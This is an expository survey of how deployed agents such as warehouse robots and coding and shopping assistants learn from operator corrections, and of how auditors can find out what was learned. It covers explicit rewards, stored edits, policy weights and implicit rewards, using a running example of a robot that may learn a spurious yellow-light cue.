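# Auditing what a deployed agent has learned from operator corrections

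## How deployed agents learn from corrections, and what an audit must find out

A deployed agent is a system that acts in the setting its makers intended it for: a robot that moves boxes, a program that edits code, an assistant that recommends products. Developers usually train such an agent, freeze it and release it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and argue against it because the world keeps changing after training ends. Some commercial systems already keep learning after release. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day, learns from programmers' reactions to its suggestions. Its developers need only one and a half to two hours to release a model and gather the data for the next update.

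People can also teach an agent more directly, by correcting it. A correction is any intervention that shows the agent what it should have done. For example, someone might take over the controls, nudge a robot's arm, edit a draft, or say that the agent should have looked at the file first. An operator is the person who supervises a deployed agent and can correct it. Auditing the agent means finding out what it has learned from these corrections. This is hard because a correction shows the agent what to do in one situation, but not why.

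### One robot, two aisles

A warehouse robot might carry boxes to a packing station by a short aisle or a long one. Sometimes a worker stands in the short aisle, and each time an operator diverts the robot to the long one. A yellow light over the short aisle happens to be on every time. After a few weeks, the robot takes the long aisle unprompted whenever the worker is there and the light is on. It may have learned to avoid people, but it may equally have learned to avoid yellow lights or the short aisle.

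The *state* is the robot's situation, including its position, where people are standing, and whether the light is on. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as turning into the short aisle. The *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. With the worker and the light in view, it might have given turning into the short aisle a probability of 0.9 before the corrections and 0.05 after them. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

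A *reward* is a number that scores a state, an action or a whole trajectory. Suppose the robot loses one point per second of travel and 500 points for passing close to a person. If the short aisle takes 40 seconds and the long aisle takes 70, the short aisle scores −40 when empty, which is better than the long aisle's −70, but −540 when occupied, which is worse. A designer can write this reward function down, but a policy can also behave as if it had such a reward when no reward function exists anywhere in the system. This is called an *implicit reward*.

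The three possible lessons lead to these choices:

| Situation | Learned to avoid people | Learned to avoid yellow lights | Learned to avoid the short aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in short aisle, light on | long | long | long |
| Worker in short aisle, light off | long | short | long |
| Short aisle empty, light on | short | long | long |
| Short aisle empty, light off | short | short | long |

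Every correction falls in the top row, where all the possible lessons lead to the same behavior. The light is a spurious feature because it was present during the corrections but was not the reason for them. If the robot learned to respond to the light, it will drive at a worker when the bulb fails. If it learned to avoid the aisle, it will only waste time, and nobody may notice for months.

### Three places to keep a lesson

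The designers may have given the robot an explicit reward, a separate function that an auditor can read or query without the policy. A push from the operator then changes numbers in that function, such as the penalty for passing close to a person, and a planner uses those numbers to choose the route. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat physical corrections as evidence about a reward in this way, though they note that most work on corrections changes the robot's trajectory, not its reward.

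The next possibility is that the system keeps the detour itself, as an edited trajectory. For a language-model agent, the counterpart is a written note, such as "use the long aisle when someone is in the short one". *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a memory of short notes, separate for each user, which the software can list, look up by number and overwrite. An auditor can read these notes, which are good evidence of what the system stored but weak evidence of what the agent will do. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on new coding tasks with 29 checks drawn from real correction cases. With Mem0, a system that stores past exchanges and retrieves the relevant ones, the agents still violated 57.5% of the checks. With the full list of rules in the prompt, they violated 45%.

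Or the lesson may be stored only in the policy's weights, the numerical parameters of the network that picks the actions. Training changes many of these numbers slightly, and afterwards the robot turns the other way. Nobody has entered a penalty for people or a sentence about aisles that an auditor could read, so the auditor has to infer the lesson from the robot's behaviour, the network's output probabilities or its internals.

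### How corrections reach the weights

What the training data contain depends first on how the operator intervenes. In a takeover correction the operator replaces the robot's action entirely. In a partial correction the operator only shifts it. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, write the recorded action as

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{exp}},$$

where $a^{\text{robot}}$ is what the robot would have done, $a^{\text{exp}}$ is what the operator wants, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the correction. At $\alpha = 1$ this is a takeover. Suppose the robot steers 20 degrees left, toward the short aisle, while the operator wants 20 degrees right, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The recorded action is then 8 degrees left. The log files this as a correction, yet it still points the robot at the worker, and most of it is the robot's own earlier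 habit.

The simplest way to use takeovers is imitation. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure that robot studies still use as a baseline. A policy trained on ordinary demonstrations drives while a human expert watches. When the expert judges that the vehicle has entered an unsafe situation, he takes uninterrupted control until things are safe, then hands it back. For each moment of the takeover, the software stores what the policy could observe and what the expert did. It adds these pairs to all the earlier ones, retrains the policy on the whole collection, and starts the next round. In the driving experiments, the first policy learned from 10,000 recorded actions, and each later round added roughly 2,000. Retraining adjusts the weights to lower a loss such as $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is small when the policy $\pi$ gives the expert's action $a$ a high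 probability in state $s$ and has no term for workers or lights.

HG-DAgger adds only the operator's takeovers to its training data. When the robot drives through the empty short aisle and the operator doesn't intervene, that run isn't added. Unless the original demonstrations include such runs, nothing in the data prevents the policy from learning to avoid the aisle entirely. Kelly and colleagues also point out that the human has information the policy lacks. If a shelf hides the worker from the robot's camera but the light is visible, the light is the best cue the policy has, and more careful training can't change that.

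More recent systems do keep the actions that the operator did not correct. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran one such system, TIDE, on a two-armed robot. TIDE marks every executed action as human or policy. It trains on 50-step stretches that come wholly from one source, with the mark as an extra input to the network. The learner publishes new weights after every five accepted episodes, and a whole session takes less than an hour. Only episodes that the operator confirms as successful enter the training set, so an auditor with only that set will not find the failed episodes.

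Preference training uses the takeover and also keeps what the robot was about to do. In PHIL, the method of Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, the operator wears a headset that draws the robot's planned motion for the next second and a half. If the plan looks wrong, she takes over before the robot carries it out. The policy goes on producing plans in the background, and the software pairs each plan she evidently rejected, $A^-$, with the actions the robot then executed from the same state, $A^+$. Training lowers

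$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(A^-) - \ell(A^+)]\big),$$

averaged over the pairs, together with an ordinary imitation loss on the original demonstrations. Here $\ell$ is the policy's imitation loss on a stretch of actions, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the comparison counts. The weights move until the policy fits the correction better than its own discarded plan. With five correction episodes per condition, average success over the tasks rose from 44.0% under HG-DAgger to 70.3% for one type of policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for a larger pretrained one.

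Such pairs carry more information than takeovers alone, but they do not resolve the problem of the yellow light. Both halves of a pair start from the same state, with the same worker and the same light present. The pair therefore shows that the long aisle was better in that state, but not whether the worker or the light was the reason.

Reinforcement learning, the remaining route, raises the probability of actions that earned a high score. For a language-model agent, the action is a reply, and the score can come from whatever the user does next. OpenClaw-RL (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a personal assistant called OpenClaw. A second model, the judge, uses the user's next message to rate the agent's reply +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority rating becomes the score. The judge also checks whether the message contains a usable correction and, if so, condenses it into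 a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and computes the probability that the same agent would now assign to each word of its original reply. Training then moves the probabilities the agent assigns without the hint toward those it assigns with it. After every 16 collected samples, the system uses both the score and the hint in one combined update of the agent's weights.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated users, a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. They counted the sessions until the agent met a user's preferences from its first reply three times in a row. This took an average of 10.3 sessions when all three users trained one shared model. It took 15.0 when each trained a separate model, about the same as the 15.1 Mem0 needed without changing any weights. The preferences raise the warehouse problem again. The teaching assistant wants specific,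 detailed grading, and the simulation counts any grading under 100 tokens (word fragments) as insufficient, so an agent that passes may have learned to grade thoroughly or only to write more.

LOFA, described by Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, applies similar methods to logs from real customers of Jingyan, a shopping agent on the Chinese retail site JD.com. It trains an eight-billion-parameter model in two stages, both of which change all the model's weights. The first stage uses purchases. For each logged session, the agent writes several recommendation lists, and training favours those that place the item the customer bought closer to the top. The second stage uses customers' written reactions to the agent's replies. A language model classifies each reaction and explains what was wrong with the reply. The agent, given the reaction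 and explanation, then serves as the teacher for a version of itself that has not seen them.

After both stages, the purchased item came first in 42% of test sessions, up from 27%. The share of replies that resolved the customer's complaint rose from 55% to 60%, but this figure is less reliable because the same model picked out the complaints and graded the replies. The make-up of the second-stage data matters more for an audit. Only 608 of the 7,437 training examples are explicit criticisms. The labelling model classified another 4,888 as cases where the agent could have guessed what the customer wanted before the customer said it. Much of what LOFA treats as correction therefore depends on one model's interpretation of customers' remarks.

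OpenClaw-RL and LOFA both compute scores, but an auditor can't query either scorer as an explicit reward for situations to which nobody has reacted yet. OpenClaw-RL's judge needs the user's reaction, and LOFA's purchase score needs the purchase. The updated agent's preferences in those situations exist only in its weights.

### Four questions for an audit

*What did the agent learn?* In the warehouse, the auditor must determine whether the agent learned to respond to people, lights, the aisle or some mixture of them. Even an agent that copies its corrections faithfully may not learn the right behavior. *Q-OIL* (2026) finds that real human interventions in robot manipulation are suboptimal and can diverge from the policy the robot is learning.

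*Does the lesson extend correctly to new situations?* Even a robot that did learn to avoid people may be wrong to avoid a worker who is standing in the aisle waiting for the box. A large part of this question is how widely the lesson applies. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) asks whether the lesson from a user's rejection of an itinerary holds for that session, that user, a group of similar users or everyone. An agent that updates one shared set of weights applies the lesson to everyone by default, unless its training data give it some way to tell the cases apart.

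*What did the latest update change?* An update meant to correct one behavior can disrupt others. When Pathak and Krishna trained a simulated robot arm on corrections from two ordinary users with different preferences, task success fell from 92% to 60%. An agent that gets new weights every five episodes or every 16 samples also produces many updates to examine, and a fault may build up across them.

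An audit must find out whose corrections caused a learned behavior. This is complicated because people correct a robot that others have already changed. If the morning operator has taught it to avoid the short aisle, the evening operator never sees it go in and has no occasion to correct it there. Because of her colleague's corrections, her part of the log contains nothing about the behavior the auditor is investigating.

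### What the auditor can get at

How far an audit can go on these questions depends on the auditor's access. An outside auditor may see only outputs. OpenClaw-RL, for instance, keeps its policy on a server, and the user's software sends requests and receives replies. An auditor who sees only outputs can still stage the missing rows of the table, a worker without the light and a light without a worker, and watch what the robot does. Such tests easily miss rare behaviour. If a robot has a 1% chance of entering the occupied aisle on each trial, there is about a 37% chance that it will never enter in a hundred independent trials.

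If the system also reports action probabilities, the auditor can read that one per cent from a single query. An auditor who also has the reference policy, which is the policy saved before the update, can compare the probabilities that the old and updated policies assign to the same action. The logarithm of their ratio, called the log-ratio, is used to reconstruct an implicit reward. Many robot policies produce a motion by gradually refining random noise and never compute its probability. To compare two motions, Jiang and colleagues use the training loss instead.

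An auditor with access to the weights can run the policy offline on any input, including situations too dangerous to stage, and look for the learned preference inside the network. To isolate the effect of an update, the auditor also needs the old checkpoint, the copy of the weights saved before the update, to compare with the current weights. TIDE helps by changing weights only between episodes, so each run comes from a single version of the policy.

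Auditors can use logs to trace a policy's weights to the people who corrected it. For every session, Pathak and Krishna's log stores who corrected the robot and when, the corrections, what the robot would have done at each one, the random seed and length of the training run, and the policy from before the update. Repeating these updates in order from the starting policy reproduces the deployed policy exactly, so the old checkpoints are useful but not necessary if the rest of the log is complete. A list of corrections without their order and the seeds is not enough. If someone in the log asks for removal, Pathak and Krishna conclude that the operator must rebuild the policy without that person's corrections, then delete the log and every checkpoint saved since that person's first session, which leaves a later auditor with neither.

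## Inspecting explicit rewards and edited trajectories

Much of the research on explicit rewards concerns robot arms that work next to people, where the natural way to correct the robot is to push it.

### How a push changes a reward

A conventional robot arm treats a push as a disturbance. It gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence that the robot's reward is wrong. Their robot describes a path by its features, which are measurements such as the path's length or its height above the table, and each feature has a weight. If $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the feature totals along a path $\xi$ and $\theta$ lists the weights, the path's score is $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. The robot plans the path with the highest score, $\xi_R$. When someone pushes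 the arm, the software bends this path in the direction of the push and takes the result, $\xi_H$, as the path the person wanted. It then changes the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. A feature's weight rises if the corrected path has more of that feature than the original, and falls if it has less. The robot replans with the new weights and carries on with the task.

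The rule follows from a model of the person. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people tend to choose paths that score well under the weights they have in mind, but prefer not to move the robot far from its plan:

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_H) - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2\big).$$

They also assume that the right weights are probably close to the starting weights $\theta_0$. The effort term, with $\lambda$ in front, does not depend on the weights, so it drops out. After some approximation, the most probable weights are $\theta_0$ plus $\alpha$ times the sum of all the feature differences so far. An auditor with a log of the paths can therefore calculate how much each push added to each weight. Subtracting one person's terms would not fully remove her influence, though, because the others were correcting a robot that she had already changed.

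Suppose the warehouse robot scores a route by three features: its length in seconds, whether it passes a worker, and whether it passes a lit yellow light. The time weight stays fixed at −1, the other two start at 0, and the step size is 10. The operator diverts the robot from the short aisle, which has a worker and a light, to the long aisle, which has neither. Both features drop from 1 to 0, so both weights fall by 10. The short aisle now scores −40 − 10 − 10 = −60, still better than −70 for the long one, and the operator has to step in again. After the second correction both weights are −20:

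| Situation | Short aisle | Long aisle | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in short aisle, light on | −80 | −70 | long |
| Worker in short aisle, light off | −60 | −70 | short |
| Short aisle empty, light on | −60 | −70 | short |
| Short aisle empty, light off | −40 | −70 | short |

From then on the robot takes the long aisle whenever the worker and the light appear together, so the operator stops correcting it and the weights stop changing. The penalties for passing a worker and passing a light are each worth 20 seconds of reward, so neither alone outweighs the 30-second detour. If the bulb fails, the robot will drive at the worker. Nobody watching it on ordinary days will notice a problem, but an auditor who reads the weights can see that the two penalties are equal and that the one for passing a worker is too small.

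Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, try to reduce this kind of unintended learning by changing only the weight of the feature that changed most in each correction. For example, a person pulling a cup down toward the table may accidentally also pull it toward her own body. In a simulation of this case, the person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when every weight could change and 3.56 when only one could. The two methods did equally well with a simulated person who made no accidental changes.

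In the warehouse, though, the worker and the light change by the same amount, so the software has to break the tie. If it always picks the light, the robot ends up after four corrections with a penalty of 40 for lights and none for workers. If it always picks the worker, the robot learns the right lesson. In both cases the weights look more conclusive than before, but the corrections contain no more evidence.

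Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original update with ten people, who corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. The participants had to keep the cup upright, bring it closer to the table, or steer it around a laptop. They needed less force and less time with the learning robot than with one that only gave way when pushed. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they did not find its responses any easier to anticipate (4.7 against 4.9). People who have taught a robot successfully may therefore still be poor judges of what it will do next. The learning problem was also easy, because the robot had only two features, including the right one, and the researchers had shown the participants the desired path.

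All of this depends on how much one infers from a correction. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assumes only that the corrected path is better than the one it replaced, since it may only be an acceptable recovery from a bad position. Wang also uses the moments before the person steps in. One version of the method assumes that the robot's behavior looks steadily worse until the intervention, and another assumes that it first improves and then declines. On 876 corrections from 120 people, comparing the planned and corrected paths was particularly good for inferring the person's goal, while comparing the earlier moments was good for forecasting when people would intervene. Timing might also help with the yellow light. If the light has been on all morning and the operator intervenes just as the worker steps into the aisle, the operator is probably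 responding to the worker rather than the light.

### When the right feature is missing

An explicit reward can only assign blame to features it has. If the designers never gave the robot a feature for people, no number of corrections will produce a penalty for passing close to them. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, describe a method, FERL, that lets the robot notice such a gap and ask for help. It models the person's corrected path $\tau_H$ as

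$$P(\tau_H \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau_H)}}{\int e^{\beta R_\theta(\bar\tau)}\,d\bar\tau},$$

where $R_\theta$ is the reward under the current features and the integral runs over all the paths the person could have chosen. The number $\beta$ measures how well the features explain what the person did. When the correction makes sense in terms of the known features, the estimate of $\beta$ is high and the robot updates its weights as usual. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

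The person does this with *feature traces*. To teach distance from a laptop, she places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions. The feature should only decrease along each trace, so the earlier of any two positions should have the higher value. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in the experiments, yields 741 comparisons, and a small neural network learns the feature from them. The software adds the network to the reward with a weight of zero, then uses the push it could not explain earlier to set the new weight.

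Bobu and colleagues used a real robot arm to compare FERL with a method that learned a whole reward network from task demonstrations. FERL's reward was closer to the true one in all three tasks, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve people then taught features in a simulator, and their features were much closer in quality to the experts' than to a random network's. However, the researchers told them which feature to teach. An operator who grabs a robot's arm because something looks wrong may not know which feature to teach it.

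The resulting reward is only partly readable. An auditor can see that the new feature has a weight of, say, −10, but the feature is a neural network with up to 27 inputs, and it may not measure what a label like "distance from the laptop" describes. Bobu and colleagues checked their features by plotting the network's output for 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. They also had trouble with spurious features inside the network, and training on positions and orientations together was so difficult that they used only one or the other.

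A bigger problem for the warehouse is that the robot asks for help only when its features can't explain a correction. If it has a feature for yellow lights but none for people, the lights explain every diversion perfectly, so its confidence stays high and it never asks. It will detect that a feature is missing only when a bulb fails, it heads for the worker, and the operator stops it in an aisle where none of its features explains the correction.

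*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes a more direct way to separate such explanations. In its method, FERRET, the robot's motion stays fixed and the person changes the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also lengthens the arm's path, changes its posture and takes it farther from the edge of the table, while moving the laptop does none of these things. In the warehouse, the operator would keep the robot's route through the short aisle and remove the worker while leaving the light on. The operator can rule out the light as the problem if the route is now acceptable.

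Ngui and colleagues tested this with a cup next to the laptop, when the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When the corrections moved the robot, none of their models could identify which object to avoid, and all of them learned to avoid the place where both had stood. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, one model, which received hand-built descriptions of the spatial relation between the robot's hand and each object, learned a feature close to the right one. Two models that had to learn these relations avoided too large an area, and FERL could not connect the feature with the laptop at all. The new corrections therefore contained the missing information, but most of the models failed to use it properly. Ngui and colleagues generated the traces themselves and have yet to study how ordinary people would edit a scene.

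They also tested a conditional preference, in which the robot should avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. They added "no preference" traces, which show situations where nothing needs avoiding. FERL, which has no input for whether a cup is open, learned the same feature for both cups, while the two graph models had close to zero error for the closed one. Such traces would be useful in the warehouse, where a recorded run through an empty aisle under a lit light is good evidence that the light doesn't matter.

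### Rewards that are explicit but hard to read

The warehouse reward is easy to audit because it has three weights with sensible names. But many learned rewards are neural networks that map an image to a number. An auditor can query such a network as often as she likes and still not know what in the image affects its output.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, made what they believed was the first attempt to apply neural-network interpretability methods to rewards. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners of a small grid. The true reward compares two successive images and gives 1 if the agent now covers a square where the goal was. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward, then made a saliency map, which uses the network's gradient to show how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly.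 The network responded mainly to the second image, so it couldn't be following the true rule, which needs both.

An agent standing on the goal hides it, so Michaud and colleagues guessed from the saliency map that the network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. They tested this with artificial images. With no goal in the scene, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With a goal in each corner and the agent on one, it was close to 0. With many goals, it became negative. An auditor could test the yellow light the same way, by giving the warehouse reward an image of a worker under an unlit bulb.

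They found a similar shortcut in the video game Seaquest by mapping how much the reward network's output changes when part of the image is blurred. The network responded most consistently to the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step later and doesn't help predict the reward, so the network responded to the ball.

The effect of these shortcuts on behavior is harder to determine. In a version of the grid with two goals, the learned reward was badly wrong, yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Many different rewards lead to the same behavior, but saliency methods treat every change in output as equally important. In Seaquest, hiding the score made the learned reward much noisier, but the score that agents reached with it fell only from 712 to 540. The researchers had to think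 for themselves of a case where the grid reward would fail completely, such as an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it.

These networks learned shortcuts even though their labels came from the true reward and contained no human errors. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods can reveal problems but can't guarantee that none remain.

### Rewards built to be read

Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a readable form for the reward from the start. A *reward tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions about features, such as "is the altitude below 50?", that ends in a number. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) introduced a method for learning such trees from comparisons between trajectories, using both human and synthetic feedback. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley,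 Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refined the method and tested it on simulated aircraft.

The method first gives each trajectory a total score that fits the comparisons, then uses a tree of questions to divide these totals among individual steps. Each end point of the tree, called a leaf, covers a set of situations. A leaf's reward is the average score per step of the trajectories that passed through it, weighted by how many steps each spent there. For example, trajectory A might score −20 over 20 steps, or −1 per step, and trajectory B −100 over 20 steps, or −5 per step. If a leaf contains one step of A and three of B, its reward is (−1 − 5 − 5 − 5)/4 = −4. The software builds the tree by adding whichever question most improves the tree's predictions of the comparisons, then removes questions that contribute too little.

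In one task the aircraft had to chase another. A formula supplied the preferences, so the researchers knew what the tree should have learned. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, give it as

$$R = -\big(|\text{dist} - 20| + 10 \times \text{line-of-sight error} + 5 \times |\text{roll}| + 100 \times [\text{alt} < 50]\big),$$

where the last term applies only below an altitude of 50. The best tree had 17 leaves. It had found the altitude limit exactly, but not the ideal distance of 20: the shortest distance in any of its questions was 43.3. It also asked about features that played no part in the formula, such as how fast the aircraft were approaching each other. An auditor can find all this by reading a single page.

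She can also trace a reward to the data behind it. One leaf gave a high reward for being far from the other aircraft, which made no sense. It contained a single step from one trajectory and had inherited that trajectory's score, which was among the best in the set. The leaf for flying too low contained 30 steps from four trajectories. In all 49 comparisons between a trajectory that entered this leaf and one that entered the neighboring leaf, the one that stayed higher was preferred. With corrections, an auditor could likewise trace a suspicious penalty to the occasions that produced it.

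Using a readable form for the reward lowers performance, as *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes in arguing for explaining rewards after training instead. Bewley and colleagues measured how much performance an agent lost by using a learned reward in place of the true one, where a 100% loss means it did no better than random. The median loss in the three tasks was 12%, 4% and 5% with trees, and at most 1.4% with neural networks. The loss with trees seems modest for an aircraft controller that has to be certified, although these figures come from synthetic preferences. Performance held up until about 20% of the preferences were wrong, which is encouraging for human data.

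A tree would not solve the warehouse problem on its own. Because the worker and the light always appear together, splitting on either one divides the data in the same way, and a second split on the other adds nothing. The finished tree might test only for the light. Any auditor would know that this was wrong, but only from her own understanding of warehouses.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, turn that understanding into a formal test. They give the example of a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for pedestrians with dogs. The car might need to learn to stop for pedestrians or dogs, but the data fit equally well with stopping only when both are present, or with stopping for every object, including a plastic bag. Their system, REVEALE, keeps a probability distribution over candidate reward functions that fit the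 data. A human tester picks a situation, and the system shows the reward that the most probable candidate assigns to it and how much each feature contributed. The tester passes or fails this explanation. If she fails it, she can supply the correct contributions or compare the explanation with another candidate's and say which is closer to the truth. The system then recalculates the probabilities, and the test repeats.

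This procedure is useful because the tester doesn't need to think of the unusual situation in advance. She asks about a pedestrian with dogs, a scene that is in the data, and sees that the dogs contribute almost nothing, so she learns that the car may not stop for a dog without a pedestrian. In the warehouse, she would ask about the usual scene and see a contribution of −20 from the worker and −20 from the light.

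For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Mahmud and colleagues show that the final reward agrees with both the original data and all the tester's answers. But the system gives zero probability to any candidate reward that conflicts with an answer, so a single mistake by the tester can permanently rule out the right one. The test also needs features that a person can recognize, such as "dogs", because a tester would have trouble judging the contribution from a patch of pixels.

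For language models, an explicit reward is usually a large network that scores a reply, with no short list of features to check. The usual evaluation counts how often the network scores the better of two replies higher on a fixed set of examples. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether the network's confidence in the better reply drops across the whole set when the examples change as they might in real use. The test also measures how large the drop is and whether chance could explain it. Suppose a reward model has learned from a teaching assistant who wanted specific, detailed grading. An auditor could pad the worse grading in each pair with empty sentences and run the test. A clear drop would suggest that the model rewards length. The test covers only the changes the auditor thinks to try, so a model that passes may still have other weaknesses.

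### Storing the edit itself

Some systems draw no general conclusion from a correction and simply keep the corrected version. For a robot arm, this means bending the planned path and following the result. Bajcsy and colleagues compute the bent path as

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H,$$

where $U_H$ is the force of the push, which is zero except at the moment of contact, $\mu$ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix $A$ determines how the bend spreads to the rest of the path. Take a path of five points with fixed ends, and suppose the person pushes the middle point 10 centimeters to the left. With the simplest choice of $A$, only that point moves and the path gets a sharp kink. With a choice that penalizes differences between the shifts of neighboring points, the points on either side also move, by 5 centimeters each. The person never touched those two points. An auditor who finds the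 bent path in a log should remember that part of it comes from the designers' choice of $A$. The same is true of the weights in the earlier update, because the software computes the feature differences from this path.

Losey and colleagues compared a robot that only bends its path when pushed with one that also uses the bent path to update its reward. In a simulation, each robot carried coffee, and the person correcting it wanted the coffee kept away from a laptop. The robot that updated its reward followed the preferred path on its own after four corrections. The other took more corrections and effort because each push changed only the nearby part of its path. A robot that learns a reward can also apply a correction elsewhere. If someone pushes it closer to one table, it will move closer to a second table too. This is helpful if the person cares about tables in general, but harmful if she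 cares only about the first.

A stored path avoids this risk because it contains no information about other paths. An auditor can lay it over the original and see every point that moved. But it doesn't include the reason for the change. In the warehouse, the stored detour is a list of positions through the long aisle, with no information about the worker or the light, so something else has to determine when to use it. If the robot follows the detour on every trip, it will avoid the short aisle even when that aisle is empty. If it follows the detour only in situations that resemble the original one, whether it does so for a worker under a dark bulb depends on how resemblance is measured.

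The same ambiguity arises when people edit text. Suppose an assistant drafts an email and the user deletes the last paragraph, which offers a phone call. A line-by-line comparison shows exactly what she removed. She may want shorter emails, she may dislike phone calls, or she may know that this recipient is hard of hearing. Any of these reasons could explain the edit, just as either the worker or the light could explain the detour.

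An assistant that learns from a user's edits has to guess the preferences behind them. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, using a framework called PRELUDE, and propose a method called CIPHER. After an edit, a language model compares the draft with the user's version and writes a short description of what the user seems to want. The system stores this description with the document it came from. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past tasks, combines them, and adds the result to the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In tests on summaries and emails, with a language model simulating the user, CIPHER reduced editing more than the methods it was compared with.

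An auditor of such a system can examine the edit, the description and the list of retrieved descriptions separately. If the assistant stops offering phone calls to anyone, she might find the stored description "prefers short emails", which shows that the model inferred the wrong preference from the edit. Or she might find the correct description, attached to the hard-of-hearing recipient, and see that the system retrieved it for the wrong people. In both cases she can fix the problem by correcting a sentence, without retraining a network.

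She can also test what a stored note does by running the same request with and without it, using the same random seed. Because the weights are frozen, she can attribute any difference in the reply to the note. If she deletes the note and no other note was derived from it, the agent will behave as if the note had never existed. No operation this simple exists for a correction that training has spread across millions of weights.

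Still, the notes only partly determine the agent's behavior. The model's weights determine how it interprets "short" for a legal summary and whether it applies a preference about emails to text messages, and nobody can read those interpretations from the weights. The model may also fail to follow a note that applies, as the coding agents that Zhou and colleagues tested often did. Once a model generalizes from stored edits, an auditor faces much the same difficulty as with a policy that learned directly from corrections, though she has the edits to start from.

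| Where the lesson is stored | What an auditor can read | What generalizes | What someone can undo | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | The weights, if the features have clear meanings; for a neural network, only its scores | The reward applies wherever its features occur, including to features that received blame by accident | Someone can reset a weight by hand or restore the old reward | Which of several features that changed together was the reason; features the reward lacks; the meaning of features that are themselves networks |
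| Edited trajectory or written note | Every difference between the original and the edited version; the full text of a note | A stored path, almost nothing; a note, as far as the system retrieves it and the model applies it | Someone can delete the edit or note, along with anything derived from it | Why the person made the edit; where else it should apply; how the model interprets it |
| Policy weights | The numbers themselves, which mean little on their own | Whatever training happened to change, often in situations nobody corrected | Someone can restore an old checkpoint, which also loses later lessons, or retrain | The lesson itself, its reason and its extent |

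## Reading a reward from the change in action probabilities

An auditor who can query both the reference policy and the updated one can compare their action probabilities. If training balanced reward against distance from the reference policy, she can use this comparison to work out which reward would have produced the change.

### From probabilities to rewards

A common way to train a language model on human preferences is to fit a reward function to people's choices, then look for a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference policy. For a single choice in state $s$, the best policy $\pi$ is the one that maximizes

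$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,r(s,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

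To find the maximum, multiply each action's old probability by $\exp(r(s,a)/\beta)$, then divide by the total, $Z(s)$, so that the results add up to 1. Call these new probabilities $\pi^*$. The whole expression then equals $\beta \log Z(s)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$:

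$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the warehouse robot takes the short aisle with probability 0.8 and the long one with probability 0.2, $\beta$ is 1, and the long aisle's reward is higher by 2.77. Multiplying the long aisle's 0.2 by $e^{2.77}$, which is about 16, gives 3.2, and the short aisle's 0.8 is unchanged. Dividing both by their total of 4 gives 0.8 for the long aisle and 0.2 for the short one.

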